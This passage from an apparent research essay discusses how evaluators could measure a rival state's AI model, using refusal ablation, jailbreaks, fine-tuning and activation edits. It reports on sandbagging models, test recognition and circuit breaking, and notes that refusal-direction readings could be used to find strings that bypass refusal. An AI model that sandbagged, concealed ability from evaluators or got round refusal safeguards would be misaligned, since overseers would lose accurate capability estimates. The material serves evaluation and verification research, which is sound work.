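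The activation attacks were more useful for ranking. Where they recovered more knowledge, the five input attacks tended to recover more too. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on ordinary text showed the same relationship with the input attacks, and only these two methods were also clearly related to the secret attack's results.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict the highest score that any input attack would reach on a model. When they used four attacks to make the prediction, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 if all four were input attacks and 0.83 if they could include tampering. Tampering didn't help predict how well input attacks would do on average. It also predicted results poorly on a different biology test from the UK institute, so an evaluator can't assume that an upper estimate from one test applies to another.

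The 65 models are less varied than one might expect, because all come from Llama 3 8B and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine other versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had extra training to refuse. Fine-tuning produced more compliance than the best input attack on every version except one that had already been trained to comply with everything. Activation attacks and input attacks showed no clear relationship across these nine models, which are too few to establish whether one exists.

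A prompting score is a lower bound on what users might get from a model, and a fine-tuning score is a reasonable guess at the upper bound. Editing activations alone has not been shown to estimate that upper bound reliably. A developer who wants outsiders to bound the effect of future jailbreaks would therefore have to let them fine-tune the model as well as edit its activations.

### Which tasks have most to gain

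Without a direct test, the advantage of ablation over a jailbreak prompt has to be pieced together. Write a_E for the compliance rate with the edit and a_J for the rate with the jailbreak prompt. Let t be the jailbreak tax and m the share of accuracy that the edit destroys. If refused tasks are about as hard as the others, then

edited score / jailbroken score = (a_E / a_J) × (1 − m) / (1 − t)

The first fraction is the gain in compliance and the second is the gain in accuracy. If a prompt gets the model to attempt only 20% of the tasks and an edit gets it to attempt 98%, the gain in compliance alone makes the edited score almost five times as high. The largest gains should therefore come from tasks that the model refuses under every prompt, whatever skill they require. Carleo and colleagues' 14B coding model went from complete refusal to about 90% success after ablation. It would be such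 a case if no prompt could have made it comply, but the reported result compares ablation with the unedited model, not with prompting.

Once prompts get past refusal, the gain depends on t and m. Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on different kinds of task to measure t. The table applies the average losses they measured to a model that could solve 60% of the tasks in each category, assuming the edit does no damage.

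| Kind of task | Average loss from jailbreaks | Jailbroken score | Most that an edit could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (WMDP biology) | 12.0% | 53% | 7 points |
| Reasoning (GPQA Diamond) | 21.8% | 47% | 13 points |
| Agentic biology tasks | 40% | 36% | 24 points |

Recall has least to gain, and multiple-choice questions can usually measure it without any jailbreak.

Editing can raise the estimate more on reasoning tasks, but damage from a poor edit can cancel the extra gain. With t at 21.8% and no damage, the edited score is 1.28 times the jailbroken one. If the model loses 13% of its accuracy through the edit, as Qwen 7B did on grade-school maths, the ratio falls to 1.11.

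The averages also include many jailbreaks that an evaluator would never choose. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to the question tended to lower accuracy more. The rank correlation was 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly) and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that a complicated prompt takes up reasoning capacity the model needs for the question, but they didn't test this. Many of the long prompts were ciphers, which an evaluator doesn't need once the developer has switched off the filters. A short prompt lowers accuracy only a little, so an edit has less to recover.

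The estimate seems likely to rise most for agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task in many steps. The 40% comes from one preliminary test, though, and probably overstates the loss an evaluator would face. Gains on practical tasks can also be tiny when the model rarely refuses them, as in Isaac and Gervais's security tests.

Slight damage from an edit would also matter most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the unedited model gets each step right 99% of the time. It would finish about 61% of such tasks. If the edit lowered the success rate per step to 98%, which a short benchmark could easily miss, the model would finish only 36%. That loss is as large as the one Zhu and colleagues measured for jailbreaks, and it would cancel the whole advantage in the table's last row.

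## When something other than refusal hides the ability

Suppose ablation works perfectly in the running example. The edited model attempts all 200 tasks and solves 120, for a score of 60%, and it does as well as before on harmless tasks. The 80 wrong answers could have several causes. The model may be sandbagging, or it may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. The developer may have added a defence that garbles the model's output on dangerous topics. Or the model may never have learned the material. If any of the 80 failures could be deliberate, the model's ability lies anywhere from 60% to 100%, the same range as if it had refused those 80 tasks.

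A model can underperform while rarely refusing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model was prompted to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. It refused only 1–2% of the questions, so removing refusal could have recovered very little of the lost accuracy. The low score is itself evidence of hidden ability, because guessing would get about 25%, and a model that does much worse than that probably knows some of the right answers and avoids them. Checking for scores below chance could miss a model that deliberately matched the score of a weaker one.

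### Password-locked models

To find out whether a method uncovers hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by fine-tuning them to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the model can do. A method that works without the password can then be judged by how much of the lost score it restores:

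recovery = (edited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 90% with the password, 10% without it, and 70% after an edit without it, the recovery is 60/80, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the whole ability. It could also restore abilities they had locked with a different password. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them.

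Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods in a 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, and found that adding vectors to the activations failed where fine-tuning worked. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got a much better result by editing activations with the reference-setting method that Marshall and colleagues had used on refusal. The reference here is the model's honest state, meaning its activations when the prompt contains the password.

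Le and colleagues ran about 40 questions through each model with and without the password, and took the difference between the average activations at each layer as a direction. They then left the password out and set the model's activations along that direction to their average value with the password. They edited five layers, chosen one at a time by how closely the edited model's answer probabilities matched the unlocked model's. Editing more layers could make the result worse. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, editing the five chosen layers recovered 100% of the lost score, while editing every layer in roughly the last two thirds of the model recovered only 45%.

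The table shows the percentage of the lost score that each method recovered on grade-school science questions. Figures above 100 mean the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

| Model | Score lost to the lock, in points | Set to honest value | Set to zero | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80 | 98 | 34 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 98 | 97 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 98 | 61 | 100 |
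| Qwen2.5 32B | 98 | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94 | 101 | 77 | 101 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90 | 99 | 90 | 103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 101 | 96 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 96 | 68 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82 | 98 | 25 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 99 | 74 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 100 | 101 | 100 |

Random noise recovered at most 3%, and random edits at most 1%. The method also worked on some models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B.

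However, these locks are so crude that an evaluator would have noticed something wrong from the scores alone. Every model lost at least 77 points, so none can have averaged more than 23% when locked, which is less than it would have got by guessing.

### Why setting the position to zero often fails

In the locked Qwen2.5 1.5B, activations lay at about −28 along the direction Le and colleagues found, and in the unlocked model at about 68. The researchers moved the position from one value to the other in small steps. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way across, and then levelled off. That midpoint corresponds to a position of

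−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ 31

Zero is only 29% of the way across, so an edit that sets the position to zero usually stops short of the threshold. Adding a vector that is too small fails for the same reason. Ablation works on refusal in many models because their activations on harmless requests lie near zero. When Le and colleagues only prompted models to answer wrongly, the honest state was also near zero, and setting the position to zero recovered 85–102% of the lost score in two models. In a wider set of five models, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%.

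If an edit works only above a certain strength, an evaluator who tries several strengths can easily misread the results. A score that holds steady over a range of strengths is normally reassuring, but it also holds steady when every edit is too weak to work. An evaluator who doesn't know where the honest state lies can't tell these two cases apart.

The choice of layer also matters. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes that early layers write an intent to underperform onto one direction of the residual stream, and that a later layer reads it and determines the answer. If so, editing a single layer should work only if that layer lies between those two points. Recovery followed the theory's predictions in three models with four kinds of lock. Nobody has yet shown that the same account fits refusal, which the paper leaves to future work.

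### Finding examples of honest behaviour

The method needs very few honest examples. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a direction calculated from a single question, run with and without the password, recovered 91% of the lost score, and five questions recovered all of it. The examples don't have to be about the dangerous subject either. Le and colleagues calculated a direction from grade-school science and used it to recover about 90% of a locked model's lost score on WMDP. An evaluator could therefore find the direction without showing the developer any secret questions.

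But the examples must come from a model that is underperforming for the same reason. Le and colleagues took a direction from models prompted to answer wrongly and tried it on models with a trained lock. It recovered about 0% and was almost unrelated to the locked models' own direction. This rules out the obvious shortcut of asking the model to do badly, comparing those activations with its normal ones, and reversing the difference. A direction from a different model locked in the same way recovered 48–76%.

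An outside evaluator may have no honest examples. Only the developer knows the password if it locked the model on purpose, and there may be no password if the model underperforms because of something it picked up in training. Le and colleagues tried to do without a password by calculating a direction from the correct answers to harmless questions, but this recovered only about 28% of the score lost on the dangerous ones.

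Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) later got better results in *Activation Flow* by using 40 questions with known answers to calculate which change at one layer would make the model favour the right options. They tested this on three models, each with a prompted and a trained lock. Average accuracy on new questions rose from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% after fine-tuning and 92% for the honest models. Evaluators normally have an answer key, so they can easily supply the known answers. But the calculation also needs gradients, which the five-operation interface described earlier doesn't provide. The new direction was nearly unrelated to the honest one, with a median similarity of 0.05, so a direction that restores the answers doesn't necessarily show how the model was suppressing them.

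In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They prompted four models to answer wrongly and looked for attention heads whose activity had become less closely linked to that of related heads. Switching off those heads recovered more ability than switching off random ones in every model, though the amount varied. It lowered accuracy under honest prompts by at most 1.25 points. This method also requires comparing honest and dishonest runs.

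All these results come from models deliberately made to underperform. The most natural case in Le and colleagues' study is a set of three models that learned through rewards to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The reference-setting edit recovered 95–101% of their lost scores. In a variant where the model wrote free text instead of choosing a letter, three of the four usable training runs produced a model whose ability no edit could restore without spoiling its writing. On programming tasks, the edit recovered 92–105% of the lost score in three specialised coding models but 39% in Qwen3 4B, a general model, whose score with the password also fell by 22 points. Evaluators measuring long written work should expect less recovery than the table suggests.

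### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking is a defence that trains a model to shift its activations away from their usual positions on chosen inputs, which makes its output incoherent. Le and colleagues added it to a password-locked model, where it took effect whenever the password was missing. Before this training, the reference-setting edit recovered 99% of the lost score. Afterwards it recovered −11%, meaning the edit made the model slightly worse.

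The model still had the knowledge, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. Removing the circuit-breaking adapter brought back the ordinary password lock. Le and colleagues think that the model diverts its activations again at later layers, which undoes any fixed edit made earlier. More elaborate edits moved the activations almost exactly to where they are when the model answers honestly, but still recovered none of the hidden ability.

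Fine-tuning also did poorly, recovering no more than 19%. It may work better on other models trained this way, since Che and colleagues recovered most of the hidden knowledge in a model with the same kind of rerouting by tampering with it.

The scoring method can hide this failure. Le and colleagues tried the edit on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and it seemed to recover 89% of the lost score when judged only by which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when only coherent answers counted. A multiple-choice score after an edit may therefore greatly overstate what a user could get from the model in practice.

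### A blind test with 70-billion-parameter models

Researchers who design a lock know what they are looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to see how evaluators would do without that knowledge. A red team trained five models and chose five tests, including science questions, programming and hacking exercises. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

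Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated the smaller model on most tasks unless its prompt began with a string of unused tokens. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and it stopped when the tool descriptions were indented with two spaces instead of the usual four.

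The other three were honest but confusing. Baobab, like Oak, overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously poor scores.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

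| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The rules probably made its estimates more extreme, since winning required estimates of at least 90% for each sandbagger and at most 50% for each honest model.

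Querying the models misled the blue team most. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it to copy one. The blue team also tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, to see which models improved, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones.

Reading activations worked better. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish a model's activations when it plays an honest character from its activations when it plays a dishonest one. Cedar scored high on these probes in many tests. But double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The team only read activations, so the contest doesn't show how well editing them would have worked.

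Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single worked example of a test restored all the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises and the researchers did it afterwards. During the contest, the team fine-tuned Oak only on other tasks, and its hacking score didn't improve. This is partly why the team became less suspicious of Oak, which it had correctly identified as a sandbagger.

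Fine-tuning could also raise scores too far. Training on one example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the right password raised it by 13. Baobab, which had no hidden ability, gained 10 points on the science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove any underperformance before measuring ability, but consider it less reliable for detecting whether a model was underperforming on purpose.

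The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's scores improved and most got worse. Earlier studies had unlocked some password-locked models this way, often with training examples much closer to the test questions. For Cedar and Oak at least, removing refusal did not reveal the hidden ability.

Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates, and their sample is too small to support any. There were only ten models, five of them in an easier practice round, and one blue team, which couldn't repeat a blind test once it knew the answers. Even with a random sample of five models, two correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. The five models in the final also weren't a random sample, because the red team designed them to deceive. Models that develop sandbagging on their own might be easier to catch,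 especially if they reason about it in writing, or harder to unlock.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. An evaluator with internal access can look for a direction that represents this detection, suppress it, and see whether the score changes.

In 2025, Hua and colleagues added a vector to make a model that recognised evaluations act as if it were deployed, according to Le and colleagues. Hua's team had trained the model to write type hints, which are harmless annotations, in its Python code only during evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that steering the model towards deployment reduced this habit. The same paper cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size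 and direction of the change varied between models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that suppressing test recognition will raise a score.

Anthropic has made such edits to its own closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6. It suppressed either the model's recognition that it was being tested or its refusal while the model answered biology questions from ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. Scores stayed about the same in both cases, and Anthropic concluded that it had found no evidence of sandbagging. The result for refusal is unsurprising, because models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions.

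The result for test recognition is less reassuring because the edit didn't remove it completely. In a separate test involving blackmail, a similar edit almost stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic then looked for recognition that the model hadn't mentioned, using an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. This unmentioned recognition had fallen substantially but was still fairly common.

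That measurement may be too high. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested an evaluation. If the oracle were wrong about 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 64% of the replies that should not have been counted.

Anthropic's report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, says that suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition of tests made it modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. This might mean that the model would be less cautious in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the edit would weaken a safeguard that also works outside tests. Either way, the model became more willing to help, but the biology scores show no sign that its abilities changed.

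Newer models recognise tests more often. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it was being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, and its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

Editing a model's activations could itself reveal to the model that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions, with no false alarms, and named the concept behind the vector 71.2% of the time. These models were trained for this task, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models detect edits this reliably. Although the fine-tuned models could detect steering, it affected them more than it affected the original models.

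### Knowledge the model never learned

Sometimes there is no ability to recover, because a developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and other versions on filtered text. The strictest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

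On dangerous questions, a model trained this way can look exactly like a good sandbagger. It attempts the task, gets it wrong, and doesn't improve when the evaluator removes refusal or suppresses test recognition. This doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because Le and colleagues' edits failed in the same way on a circuit-broken model that still had its knowledge. Some of the *Deep Ignorance* models combine filtering with circuit breaking, so an edit could fail on one of those because of either method.

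Fine-tuning gives better evidence. Che and colleagues found that suppressed knowledge can return after a single training step on unrelated texts. A model that improves only after long training on the dangerous subject itself is more likely to be learning the material for the first time. The developer's records of what it filtered out would also help, if the evaluator can check them.

Filtered models are also useful for checking whether an evaluator's method gives false positives, while password-locked models show whether it can find an ability that is there. If an edit or fine-tuning appears to recover detailed knowledge from a model that never read about the subject, the method is probably teaching the model the answers, or the grader is accepting wrong ones.

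## What the evaluator may conclude about a rival's model

If a model refuses to plan a laboratory procedure and then plans it correctly once the evaluator has removed refusal, the evaluator can conclude that the model has the ability, because a correct answer to a hard, open-ended task has few other explanations. If the model still fails, the evaluator knows only that these methods didn't bring out the ability, since a failure can have many causes.

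Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state the general rule that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

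*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and has learned what the evaluator can notice. It can then work out how a weaker model would reply and give that reply instead. The evaluator receives the same text from both models, so questioning can't distinguish them. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in this way, because if it can't tell two inputs apart, it has to answer both the same way, and the evaluator can detect this. Mahran concludes that anyone who claims from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming the model cooperated.

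The proof covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but doesn't guarantee success. It also assumes that the model controls its replies. Activation editing interferes with that control, so it can reveal abilities that questions miss. But when an edited model fails, the evaluator again has only its behaviour as evidence, and can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the edit failed to remove the concealment.

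### Two objections to a positive result

An edited model's correct answers are evidence of what the original model knows if the edit couldn't have added that knowledge. Ablation only removes something, and the requests used to find the refusal direction don't contain the solution to any test task, so the knowledge in a correct 40-step plan must come from the model's own weights. This is a reply to critics who may object that the edited model is a different model and its answers can't be attributed to the original, a problem that Cen and Alur raised about access beyond queries. The reply is weaker for edits that the evaluator has tuned on questions with known answers, and weaker still for fine-tuning, which can add knowledge.

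The objection also assumes that a model has an ability only if it is willing to use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, removing refusal changes whether the model tries, and the evaluator then observes whether it succeeds. But the critics are right that a correct answer from the edited model doesn't show that a member of the public could get that answer from the product.

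The other objection is that the model guessed. A model can't produce a working program or a long protocol by guessing, but it can get a multiple-choice answer right by luck. Suppose an edit turns 20 refusals on four-option questions into attempts, and 14 of them are correct. Guessing would give about five correct answers, and the probability of 14 or more is about 3 in 100,000. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the model knows many of the 14 answers, but can't tell which ones. Asking each question twice more, with the options in a new order each time, would help, since a guess has a one in 16 chance of being right both times.

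### The finished estimate

In the running example, suppose the evaluator now has final results for the best prompts and for ablation on the same 200 tasks.

| | Strong prompting | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 102 | 116 |
| Attempted and failed | 68 | 74 |
| Refused | 30 | 10 |
| Possible score on these tasks | 51% to 66% | 58% to 63% |
| Range for all tasks of this kind | 44% to 73% | 51% to 70% |

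Ablation narrows the range on these 200 tasks from 15 points to five. The last row allows for the possibility that another 200 tasks would have been easier or harder. For a score p on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is roughly seven points here. With sampling error included, ablation narrows the range only from 29 points to 19. Refusal is no longer the main source of uncertainty, so more tasks would now help. With 2,000 tasks and the same proportions, ablation would give a range of about 56% to 65%.

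The evaluator also has to allow for damage from the edit. Suppose the unedited model solves 800 of 1,000 harmless control tasks and the edited model solves 784, a loss of 2%. Without that loss, the edited model would have solved about 118 of the 200 tasks instead of 116. The top of the range rises from 63% to 64%, or to 71% with sampling error. The bottom stays the same because damage can't create successes.

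The loss of 16 tasks in 1,000 is an estimate, and the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. At 6%, the top of the range would be between 73% and 74%, no lower than the top of the range from prompting alone. The prompting range also assumes that the prompts don't reduce accuracy. Ablation has firmly established only that the bottom of the range rises by seven points.

An evaluator with these results could sign a statement like this:

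> With its refusal direction removed at every layer, the named model solved 116 of 200 sealed tasks and declined 10. We estimate that it can solve between 51% and 71% of tasks of this kind under these conditions. The range includes a 95% sampling margin and a correction for a measured 2% loss from the edit. We did not fine-tune the model, and other methods may show that it can do more. We relied on the host to run the named model and return its true activations.

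The evaluator's statement must describe the method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a capability claim that doesn't say how the tester drew out the capability is a claim about one test configuration. The statement should also have an end date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings list the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change, for instance when the developer updates the model.

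A conclusion about "tasks of this kind" is also narrow. Barnett and Thiergart note that a score predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, but real projects don't come from a set. Someone planning an attack could do better than the score predicts by trying approaches the testers never considered.

### Testing against a threshold

Suppose two states agree that neither will build a model that can solve more than a certain share of such tasks. The table shows what the evaluator could report for four possible thresholds, using the ranges that include sampling error.

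| Threshold | After strong prompting | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Breach | Breach |
| 50% | Open | Breach |
| 60% | Open | Open |
| 80% | No breach found | No breach found |

Internal access changes the verdict only for a threshold of 50%, where it moves the bottom of the range from below the threshold to above it. A threshold of 60% still falls within the range. The whole range lies below a threshold of 80%, but the evaluator can't report "compliant", because the range was calculated on the assumption that the 74 failures were genuine. No test could meet a treaty requirement to prove compliance. The states could instead agree that a model passes if evaluators find no breach using specified methods and access.

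They could also define the threshold as a score on the sealed tasks themselves. The score would then be a simple count with no sampling error, and 58% would breach a limit of 55%. But 200 tasks may represent the danger poorly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that even when a score is reliably verified to be below a limit, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the limit addresses the original concern.

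The relevant score here is the one measured with refusal removed, because refusal doesn't restrain a state that holds the weights. The state's engineers can remove the refusal direction permanently, fine-tune the model, or train a version that never refuses, and they can switch off any filter. The model's 28% score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of what the state's laboratories could do with it.

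A negative result is weaker evidence about a rival state's model than it would be about ordinary misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of a current model if they were better than any attacker at finding its dangerous abilities, perhaps because they had access that attackers lacked. But a state that owns the model has the advantage over a foreign evaluator, because it can fine-tune with secret data for months while the evaluator has a limited interface and a deadline. The state could therefore exceed the evaluator's 71%.

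The United States and China have no agreement to test each other's models. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports was to meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would fall well short of testing each other's models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even the two leaders' understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

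The two countries may also lack the staff. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, and note that China has no single specialised body of this kind. They also expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time.

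### Whether the right model ran

Every result so far depends on the host having run the named model and returned its true activations. A host that wants its model to look weak could run a smaller model, apply the edit at only some layers, or return activations from another model so that the evaluator finds a useless direction. All of these tricks produce failures, and even with an honest host, a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

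Positive results are more reliable than negative ones, but they can still mislead. A state might want to look stronger than it is, to deter a rival or gain leverage in negotiations. It could send the tasks to a more capable model, or to a model with tools that the evaluator doesn't know about. Correct answers would then show that something on the host's side has the ability, but not that the named model does.

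*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three requirements for testing another country's model. The evaluator must know that it is testing the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. Scher and Thiergart consider the first two mostly solved in principle.

Their main proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. The processor computes a hash of the weights and code, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in them changes, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. If the hash from the test matches the hash from the deployed system, the same model ran in both places. Activation editing suits this scheme better than fine-tuning or a helpful-only model because it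 leaves the weights unchanged, so their hash would still match. The two sides could approve the code for the edit separately.

The hardware may not be secure enough to stop a state, which could sign a false hash if it extracted a chip's secret key. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the version on Nvidia's H100 processors worked on only one processor at a time, and Nvidia hadn't designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. They estimated that proof of this kind was one to four years away, and didn't know whether existing chips could ever be made secure enough.

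Less technical methods could partly replace secure chips. Inspectors could watch the test, the model could run in a data centre that both sides trust, or the evaluator could compare the model with the public version on harmless tasks. Scher and Thiergart also mention intelligence work, since a state will find it hard to hide a far stronger model that it uses throughout its economy. They expect secret use in AI research or hacking to be much harder to detect.

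Choosing between these methods is harder when the test edits activations. A fixed list of questions is easier to approve in advance than code that reads and changes a model's internals, along with rules for what the evaluator may see. For tests that need this much access, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors in a jointly trusted data centre may be the better option.

They are least optimistic about the third requirement. Evaluators may lack time or access, nobody may yet have found the best way to draw out an ability, and the developer or the model may underperform on purpose. They say treaties would need proof that an evaluator has tried hard enough, but that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. Solving the security problems would therefore make the 58% trustworthy, but the model's true capability could still be above the top of the range.

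Ordinary commercial audits have the same weakness. Of the four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, only the highest rules out serious deception by the audited company, and the paper considers the top two not yet feasible. These limits apply even to a company that has agreed to the audit and operates under the auditor's own laws, and a rival state has more to hide and more ways to hide it.

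### What the developer stands to lose

A developer asked to open its model to a foreign evaluator has reasonable objections, starting with trade secrets. The weights are at risk, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's design even from token probabilities. Evaluators who test models for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

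Limits on what leaves the server, such as returning averages instead of raw activations, reduce this risk. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's task requires, supervised rooms on the developer's premises, and a ban on wireless connections. They also list non-disclosure agreements, but these are less useful between rival states, which may recognise no common court. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the technical and physical limits.

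The second objection is that a successful test produces the material that refusal was meant to withhold. In the running example, the evaluator would have 116 correct answers to hazardous tasks. The host could instead keep the replies on its server and return only grades. A program that both sides have inspected would compare each reply with a sealed answer key, then report whether the model refused, failed, succeeded or ran out of space.

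An evaluator who sees only grades would struggle to detect deflections or judge an open-ended plan. Two or three experts approved by both sides could read a sample of replies on site and leave their notes there. This would show a few people some hazardous text and make the final score depend partly on their judgement. The evaluator would still have to reveal the hazardous knowledge in the test questions to the host's system.

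The developer may also fear that the evaluator will use what it learns against the model. Charnock and colleagues include methods for bypassing safeguards among the information that could help an attacker if it leaked. The refusal direction is of little use to someone who can only send prompts to the public product, because they can't edit its activations. It would be more useful if the weights leaked, although a thief with the weights could find the direction in an hour or so.

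Readings along the refusal direction are a greater risk. An evaluator who could get unlimited readings could search for strings that suppress it, like the one Arditi and colleagues found, using each reading to check whether the last change helped. The evaluator could then try the best strings on the public product. The host could prevent most of this by keeping the direction on its own server, limiting the number of readings, and returning none during the scored run.

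An activation edit leaves no altered copy of the model to steal, and the developer can end the session at any time. But while the interface is open, anyone who steals the evaluator's login can use a model with refusal switched off, so having the account expire matters as much as being able to reverse the edit.

Finally, the two sides need a record that neither can change. The accused state can deny a reported breach if the evaluator has kept no replies, and the host can alter the logs if it holds the only copy. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what they did. The two sides could extend these so that each side keeps an encrypted copy of every prompt, edit, reply and grade, which opens only with keys from both. If they also exchanged a hash of the log at the end of each day, they could detect later changes.

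In a dispute, a neutral party could open the log for ten randomly chosen tasks and run them again on the model with the agreed hash, using the same settings. If the host had falsified the replies to 20% of the tasks, a check of ten would include at least one falsified reply about 90% of the time. The host could still refuse to hand over its key, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how to interpret that.
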